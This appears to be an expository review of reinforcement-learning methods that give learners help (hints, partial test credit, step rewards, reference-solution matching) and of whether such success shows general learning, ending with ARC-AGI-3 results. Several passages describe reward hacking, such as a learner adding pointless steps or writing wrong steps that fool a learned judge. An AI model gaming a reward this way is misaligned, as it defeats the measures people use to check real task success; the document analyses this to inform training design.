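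They tested this explanation by telling the model to continue without repeating or referring to anything in the hint. The model became better at the guided problems but worse at the unguided ones, and its unguided solutions had much less in common with the hints. This is good evidence for the explanation, although it comes from one small model.

Hints don't always make a hard problem solvable. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) gave a model the first ten paragraphs of a stronger model's solution to each of 601 hard problems it had failed 16 times. With the hint, it still failed all 16 attempts at 219 of them. Hints also require a solution to every hard training problem, so they can't be used for problems that nobody has solved.

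### Credit for passing some of the tests

A model that writes computer programs can also be rewarded for partial success, because a program that fails some of its tests may pass others. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of partial credit to teach a model to solve a type of puzzle it had never solved.

The puzzles come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for describing the factories, so no model's training data could have included solutions written in it. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

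They tried three rewards:

- **All or nothing.** A program earned 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. The model learned nothing.
- **The share of tests passed.** The reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, while hardly any programs passed every test.
- **One, then the other.** The model trained on the share of tests passed for about 100 steps and then switched to all or nothing. For another 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. Then its success rate suddenly shot up to nearly 100%.

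The first phase may have accomplished more than the long flat stretch suggests, because success rates of one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 would both look like zero on a graph. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 programs. At the lower rate, a correct program appears about every 130 steps, while at the higher rate most steps produce at least one.

A curriculum of easier puzzles could replace the first phase, but only if the puzzles were similar enough to the target ones. Practice on a different kind of pattern matching led to near-complete mastery, but practice on about equally difficult puzzles that treated the colours as binary digits did not. The two-phase method also failed on a harder family of puzzles, in which no program ever passed every test.

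### When partial credit makes no difference

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* that partial credit sped up early learning but did not improve the final result. They trained three models on ordinary programming problems and compared runs that differed only in the reward. Most runs used GRPO, but one pair used RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation.

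| Model and method | Pass@1, all or nothing | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@16, all or nothing | Pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| The same model, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The first model also learned to solve almost the same training problems with either reward. With GRPO, it could solve 2,650 problems whichever reward it was trained on, and could not solve 774 with either. It could solve 45 only when trained with partial credit, and 52 only when trained with the other reward.

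The early speed-up was weaker with RLOO, probably because GRPO exaggerates small differences. Suppose one program in a group of eight passes a tenth of its tests and the others pass none. GRPO gives that program a score of 2.65, the same as if it had passed every test. RLOO gives it 0.1, compared with 1 if it had passed every test.

Partial credit can also reward the wrong programs. In one problem, the task was to find, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 12,345. A crude program multiplied everything together and then divided. It passed 84% of the tests before the numbers became so large that it ran out of time. Another program took a more promising approach but scored lower because of a logical error. Training on the share of tests passed would favour the crude program.

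Li and colleagues checked how often this happens in 392 groups where no program passed every test. They had a language model sort the failed programs into those that needed only a small fix and those that took a wrong approach. In 57% of the groups, the reward encouraged at least one program that took a wrong approach while discouraging one that needed only a small fix. They also found that a training update from these groups hardly changed the probability of a correct solution, because the effects of different programs tended to cancel out.

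### Comparing the two studies

The recipe itself does not explain why the results differ. Li and colleagues also tried switching rewards, after 256 of 768 steps, and gained nothing from it. The problems and the amount of practice are more likely explanations:

| | Sun and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 742 puzzles of one kind | 3,521 varied programming problems |
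| All-or-nothing reward alone | No learning | Works well |
| Practice on each problem | About 36 groups of attempts before the jump | About 14 groups in the whole run |

Partial credit can help most when a model gets no other reward. Li and colleagues' models could evidently solve many of the problems from the start, so they already had successes to learn from.

The similarity of Sun and colleagues' puzzles probably helped too. One method solves all 742, so a success on any of them helps with the rest. Ordinary programming problems require many different algorithms, so solving one for the first time may not help much with another. That could explain why 774 problems remained unsolved even with partial credit, though some might have needed more practice or a larger model.

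In both studies, training only on the share of tests passed did not produce fully correct programs on problems where the model initially had none. Sun and colleagues' success depended on switching to the true objective as soon as the model had some chance of achieving it.

### Judging each step

A mathematical argument has no tests to pass, so partial credit requires another way to judge its steps. A *process reward model* is a network trained to score each step. As Yang and colleagues describe, the first large dataset for such models came from people who labelled each step of many solutions. Later projects reduced the labour by having a model continue from each step several times and counting how often it reached the right answer. If three of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.375. These labels are often worse than human ones. For example, a wrong step can get a good score if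 the model tends to correct it later.

DeepSeek tried a process reward model early in its work on R1 and abandoned it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives two of the reasons, which are that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that such a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the learner finds ways to score highly without doing the task well. Retraining the reward model to prevent this would have required more computing and complicated the whole process.

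A learner can exploit a step reward in at least two ways. The simpler one is to write more steps. Suppose each step that looks sound earns 0.1 and a correct answer earns 1. A correct five-step solution earns 1.5, while thirty sound but pointless steps followed by a wrong answer earn 3. The same mistake made Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist ride in circles. Averaging the step scores instead of adding them would prevent this exploit.

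A learner can also produce steps that look correct to the reward model but are not, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). This is harder to prevent, because reinforcement learning makes whatever scores well more common, including wrong steps that the reward model scores highly. The danger is greatest on the problems where the learner most needs help, because correct attempts are rare there. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct and one in 50 contains an error that the reward model scores highly, a group of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance of including a correct one and a 15% chance of including one with such an error.

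### Comparing steps with a known solution

One way to avoid a learned judge is to compare the model's steps with an expert's. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, took about 1,000 difficult mathematics questions with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and split each solution into steps. A smaller model saw the question and the first few steps, reasoned in its own words, and then wrote the next step. Its reward was the similarity between its step and the expert's:

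reward = 2M / T

where M is the amount of matching text and T is the total length of the two steps. An answer in the wrong format earned −1. The private reasoning did not affect the reward, so the model could think in its own way.

This reward gives a useful signal even when every attempt is wrong, and because it is a fixed formula, the model can't exploit the mistakes of a learned judge. But it measures similarity to the expert's wording rather than correctness. Suppose the expert's step is "x + y = 12". In a character-by-character comparison, the wrong equation "x + y = 21" scores 0.9, while the correct equation "y = 12 - x" scores only 0.6.

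Training on step similarity still improved the model much more than reinforcement learning on final answers, which helped only a little, while imitating the solutions directly made the model worse. The best results came from training on step similarity first and then using reinforcement learning on final answers. As with POPE and the Manufactoria puzzles, the most successful training included the true objective.

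Fu and colleagues compare an attempt with a reference solution by its ideas rather than its wording. A language model first turns the reference solution into a list of intermediate results, called reasoning points. During training, another language model judges which of these the learner has reached, and the reward for each part of an attempt is the number of new points it adds. A correct final answer earns all the points, so the learner gains nothing by following the reference solution when another route works.

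This is close to potential-based shaping, except that Fu and colleagues deliberately let failed attempts keep their points. Under potential-based shaping, a failed attempt would have to lose its points at the end. Every failure would then total zero, and a method that compares totals would again learn nothing.

They prove that partial credit does not change which policies are best, as long as some policy can solve the problem every time. The guarantee does not cover weaker policies. As with the milestone rewards in Minecraft, a policy that always scores nine points out of ten but never solves the problem earns more reward than one that solves it half the time and otherwise scores zero.

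The method was tested on the 382 problems that a hint had made solvable. Attempts were limited to about 4,000 tokens during training, which was too short for the base model to solve any of the problems, and to about 16,000 tokens during testing.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a reward for the final answer only | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| A language model judges whether each part is correct | 0.9% | 5.4% |
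| POPE | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Reasoning points | 3.5% | 14.8% |

Rewarding progress worked better than rewarding correctness, probably because a step can be correct without bringing the model closer to a solution. The comparison with POPE is less certain. Fu and colleagues say their version told the model not to restate the hint, and Qu and colleagues had found that this instruction weakened the benefit on unguided problems. Qu and colleagues also trained with attempts four times as long.

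Allowing longer attempts during training did not always help. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the model trained on reasoning points began to guess the answer early and stop, and its pass@8 in the final test was 12.5%. Fu and colleagues suspect that this limit was just long enough to make rushing worthwhile.

### Step rewards for coding agents

Rewards come even later for coding agents, which may read files, edit code and run tests dozens of times before anyone knows whether the repair works. *FLARE* (2026) describes a step-level judge for such agents. Its training data came partly from failed attempts, in which the researchers traced the final failure back to the steps that caused it. They also inserted errors into successful attempts and let the agent continue, to see how often it could recover.

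The judge, a model with 4 billion parameters, labels each step as safe, a minor error or a critical error, and names the type of error. A formula converts the labels into rewards, using records of how often agents went on to succeed after each kind of step. Repeating the same type of error brings a growing penalty, multiplied by

1 + n(n − 1)/2

on the nth occurrence. The second is therefore twice as costly as the first, and the fourth seven times as costly, other things being equal.

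The agent's total reward is the average over its steps plus 1 if its repair passes the tests. The researchers compared this with a reward for passing alone, using the same starting model and training data:

| Benchmark | Pass or fail only | With step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 27.6% | 31.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 42.0% | 44.7% |
| SWE-Compass | 24.1% | 28.5% |

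The gains are modest, and the paper gives no margins of error. On SWE-bench Verified, the improvement is 14 of 500 tasks. But all four results are improvements, and the scores come from real tests, which an agent cannot pass just by getting high ratings from the judge.

These results cast some doubt on DeepSeek's claim that reward hacking is inevitable, at least for training on this scale. Several features of the design probably helped prevent it. Averaging removes the incentive to add steps, the formula gives less weight to actions the agent repeats often, and passing the tests still earns a separate reward. But the judge stayed fixed during training, so a much longer run would give the agent more opportunity to find the judge's mistakes.

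## Does success with built-in help show general learning?

DemoStart learned to insert a plug with the help of 20 demonstrations, OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 with a table of rewards, and a small language model learned hard mathematics with hints. All three improved at what they practised. It is less clear what to expect from them on a task for which nobody has prepared any help. A sceptic could argue as follows:

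1. The help contains information about how to solve the task.
2. A different task has a different solution, so the learner would need new help for it.
3. Success on the first task is therefore only weak evidence of what the learner could do by itself on another.

Some invented numbers show how weak the evidence can be. Suppose a researcher thinks a learner is equally likely to be general, meaning that it can often master new tasks by itself, or narrow, meaning that it almost never can. The learner then succeeds at a task:

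| | Chance that a general learner succeeds | Chance that a narrow learner succeeds | Probability that this learner is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a lot of help | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Without help | 60% | 1% | 98% |

Strong help makes success likely whether or not the learner is general, so success is only weak evidence of general learning. Failure would be more informative in this case, since it would lower the probability that the learner is general from 50% to 33%.

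Not all help contains the solution. On the 20-step walk, for example, a potential of 1 in every state greatly speeds up learning, even though it contains no information about the route. Similarly, in automatic domain randomisation, people choose what to vary, but the algorithm sets the ranges from the learner's measured performance.

The premise that a new task needs new help is most convincing for rewards. Irpan (2018) argues in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* that reward functions are hard to write because they have to capture exactly what the designer wants. This difficulty doesn't show up in Atari games because each comes with its own score. Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that algorithms could by then learn from people's preferences when no reward function was available. This makes specifying a task easier, but somebody still has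 to supply preferences for each new one.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) raises another objection to built-in knowledge, which is that its benefits don't last. He argues that researchers usually plan as if they will always have the same amount of computing power, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computing power keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it eventually do better. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computing power grows.

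Sutton's examples come from four fields. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced methods based on detecting edges and simple shapes.

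Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge always helps at first. In principle, researchers can build in knowledge and also use more computing power, but their time is limited, and the knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale up. Sutton wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

AlphaGo Zero fits this account well, but AlphaStar fits it less well because it was far weaker without human games. The lesson concerns what works over decades, so it gives little guidance to a team with a fixed budget. It also does not settle the sceptic's question, because a system that succeeded with built-in knowledge may still be good at learning. Sutton complains that the built-in knowledge makes it harder to find out how well the system learns.

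Language models are an awkward case for the lesson. They use a general method and enormous computing power, but they learn mostly from text in which people recorded their discoveries. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data will not take AI beyond what people already know. They argue that agents should instead learn mainly from their own interactions, with rewards based on measurable results in the world. R1-Zero partly fits this proposal, because it learned from having its own answers checked, but it started from a model trained on human text.

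### No learner starts blank

The sceptic's conclusion refers to what a learner can do by itself, and one reply is that no learner is ever by itself in this sense. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing information, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A truly blank learner would have no r or k and only a minimal a, such as a rule for adjusting a network's weights after a reward.

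Marcus cites the No Free Lunch theorem to show that a can't be zero. The theorem implies that no learning algorithm is best for all problems. For example, suppose a learner has seen three outcomes, each 0 or 1, and has to predict the fourth. If all sequences are equally likely, the fourth outcome is 1 half the time whatever came before, so no prediction rule does better than guessing. A learner can do better only by correctly assuming that certain sequences are more likely than others.

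The paper mainly disputes DeepMind's statement that AlphaGo Zero learned Go *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. The program's developers built in the rules and symmetries of the game and a tree search. They also made its network convolutional, so it looked for the same patterns everywhere on the board. Marcus points out that DeepMind's earlier Atari program had no built-in game rules, special board representations or tree search, and infers that this extra structure accounts for part of AlphaGo's strength. The inference is plausible, but it assumes that the Atari program would have failed at Go, and nobody had published a test of that.

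DeepMind's MuZero (2019) showed that some of the built-in structure was unnecessary. It used one algorithm for Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games, and learned to predict the effects of its moves instead of receiving the rules. But it kept tree search and a convolutional network.

Marcus also counts curricula among the built-in structure that researchers rarely acknowledge. On this view, a reverse curriculum and a convolutional network both build in prior assumptions, so it would be arbitrary to discount success achieved with one but not the other.

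This reply is right that "by itself" needs a definition, but some assumptions suit far more tasks than others. Convolution helps with almost any image, whereas a list of the 20 right actions helps with only one walk. The sceptic can therefore conclude instead that success is weak evidence about any task the built-in assumptions do not suit.

### People without their usual cues

People also get help. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* describes a hypothetical person who plays an unfamiliar board game without asking any questions and loses for weeks before barely winning. A sensible person would ask what the goal is and how to play.

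Even when nobody explains a game, people know a lot that helps them play it. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge matters. They built a browser game like the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then changed its appearance to remove one kind of cue at a time, keeping the layout, reward and shortest route the same. For each version, they recruited 120 people who had not played any of the others and told them only to finish as quickly as possible.

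| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Pictures mislead, with ice cream for spikes and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
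| Empty space is textured, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Coloured decoys hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| No visual cues about objects | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both looked like plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. General assumptions mattered more than specific facts about keys or spikes. The two most important were that anything that stands out is worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike.

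So many people gave up on the last version of the game that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment for finishing from $1 to $2.25. Many of those who finished said they managed it only by memorising the game.

The researchers also trained a reinforcement learner with a curiosity bonus on a smaller game. Removing most of the cues did not significantly affect its performance, which suggests that people slowed down because they lost useful knowledge, not because the pictures had become more complicated. But without visual similarity, the learner needed nearly twice as many actions, probably because it also started with a built-in assumption, from its convolutional network, that similar patterns have similar meanings.

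These results support the claim that much of people's speed comes from what they already know, but prior knowledge about objects doesn't explain all of it. In another small game, people needed about 3,000 actions, or just under a minute, while the learner needed about 4 million. At that pace, the 20 minutes people needed without visual cues is about 60,000 actions, which is still far fewer than the learner needed, and on a harder game. These people still knew that things fall and what the arrow keys do. They may also be better at learning, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

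Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another game, a robot could walk to a princess or find rewards hidden in empty space. All 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

The comparison with people only partly weakens the sceptic's argument. People rely on supplied knowledge, but they reuse it in thousands of games without anyone having to prepare it again for each one.

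### When one working policy is enough

An engineer who accepts the sceptic's argument can still set it aside when building a robot that will only ever insert plugs. The engineer needs to know only whether the policy works reliably in the conditions where the robot will be used. Built-in knowledge may even be preferable. Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which would not survive long if it had to learn everything by experience.

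For this engineer, needing new help for each task means more work, but it doesn't weaken the evidence. Recording DemoStart's demonstrations took half an hour, and doing the same for ten tasks would still be little work. A company that needed policies for thousands of tasks would have more reason to pay for a general learner. Some readers of OpenAI's Rubik's Cube announcement made the mistake of treating a policy built for one job as evidence of general ability.

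### Chollet's measure of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed accounting for this help when measuring intelligence. He argues that skill alone is a poor measure because a system with unlimited prior knowledge or practice can become highly skilled without being able to generalise. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, "with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". Priors are what the system has before training, and generalisation difficulty is how much the test differs from the practice.

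In simplified form, the score for one task is

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the full measure averages this over many tasks. It expresses the quantities in terms of information, and counts priors and experience only insofar as they are relevant to the task.

Suppose two learners practise on the same mazes and then take a test on new ones. The generalisation difficulty is the same for both, so it does not affect the comparison.

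| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information supplied in advance | 400 bits | 100 bits |
| Relevant information gained from practice | 100 bits | 150 bits |
| Success on new mazes | 90% | 75% |
| Percentage points of success per 100 bits | 18 | 30 |

A company that only needs to solve mazes should choose A, which is more skilled. But B did more with less information, so it is more intelligent by this measure and probably a better choice for an unfamiliar task.

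The measure is hard to apply because nobody knows how to count the relevant bits in a real system. If B were a network whose pretraining had included 500 bits about mazes instead of 100, its score would fall from 30 to about 12, below A's. The theoretical definition uses the length of the shortest program that produces a solution, which no general procedure can calculate. In practice, researchers have to choose tasks where prior knowledge should help little, or compare learners with similar priors.

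The definition of intelligence as efficient learning is also disputed. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March, puts some of these ideas into practice. Its turn-based games require only basic notions such as objects, and no language or outside knowledge. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of available actions at each step. It gets no rules, stated goal or shaping reward, and has to work out from experience what counts as winning.

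The score depends on both success and the number of actions. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as people playing for the first time. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, bases this scoring on Chollet's 2019 paper and says it measures how efficiently a player turns information from the game into a working strategy.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, people could solve all its games, and the best AI systems scored below 1%. By July, the highest verified score was still under 8%, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra almost completed the test in September. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that one version of the model needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The human figures came from about 500 members of the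 public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for puzzle skill.

The scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The alternative, a provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize gives GPT-6 Astra's scores with both, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports those of two other models:

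| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%. OpenAI had already found in July that the same two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

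A better memory counts as help but contains no information about any of the games. The harness that Zeng and colleagues built is closer to task knowledge because it supplies a working method, in which the model writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and plans with it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% without this harness and 95.4% with it. Some of the gain came from Zeng and colleagues rerunning games that had gone badly and keeping the better score. But the method is the same for every game, so nobody has to prepare new help for each one.

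These results seriously challenge the premise that a new task needs new help. The best models can now learn unfamiliar games without demonstrations, shaping or instructions, and in fewer moves than most people. But the score measures only what happens during the game. Chollet's full measure would also account for what a model learned from training on vast amounts of text, which may include descriptions of many similar games. ARC Prize also says that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world, so the results are weaker evidence about tasks without these properties.

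### Four ways to test for general learning

Researchers can test how much a success depended on help by removing the help, perturbing the environment, changing the task, or using the same training method on many tasks.

Removing the help is the most direct test of whether a learner needed it. If the learner still succeeds, the help was unnecessary for that task, although Marcus notes that what suffices for one narrow class of tasks may not suffice for others. A failure is harder to interpret, because the learner might have succeeded with more training or with settings tuned without the help. A fair test would therefore tune the unaided learner separately and train it for longer. Other help may also remain, as it did when OpenAI trained a Dota 2 system on wins alone but kept the scripts. With language models, the test cannot remove all the help, because without pretraining there would be no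 model to test.

Changing the environment shows whether a policy works only under its training conditions. The Montezuma's Revenge program, for example, scored far less when the game sometimes repeated its actions. This drop doesn't show that the help caused the brittleness, since Go-Explore also trained from recordings and was affected much less. A drop also doesn't rule out general learning. People can learn new games, yet they took 11 times as long to finish Dubey and colleagues' game without its visual cues. Withstanding every disturbance doesn't show general learning either, because the policy may still be able to do only one task.

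Changing the task can test the policy, if the system gets no practice on the new version, or the learning algorithm, if it does. Marcus suspects that AlphaZero would have to train from scratch to play on a board of a different size, or to try to lose instead of win. A person could do either immediately. A failure without practice would show that the policy is narrow, but the learning algorithm might still master the new version quickly.

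How general a model's learning appears also depends on which new tasks it is tested on. According to ARC Prize, one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles with worked examples, but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games it has to explore. Someone who tested it only on more puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2 would greatly overestimate how well its skill carries over to such games.

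The best test of whether each task needs new help is to use one recipe on many tasks without adjusting it. AlphaZero used almost identical settings for three board games, and Hafner and colleagues used one configuration of DreamerV3 for more than 150 tasks. If a recipe succeeds on all 20 tasks chosen at random from some class, a researcher can be 95% confident that it would succeed on at least 86% of the tasks in that class. This bound doesn't apply to tasks outside the class. PPO, for instance, solved most of the BRIDGE tasks but few of those in the Effective Horizon Challenge.

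A learner with fixed settings can still get help that varies from task to task. DreamerV3 kept the same configuration in Minecraft, but it also had milestone rewards and easier controls. Developers may also have tuned the settings to the test tasks before fixing them. To prevent this, someone else can choose the tasks after the settings are fixed and keep them private until the test.
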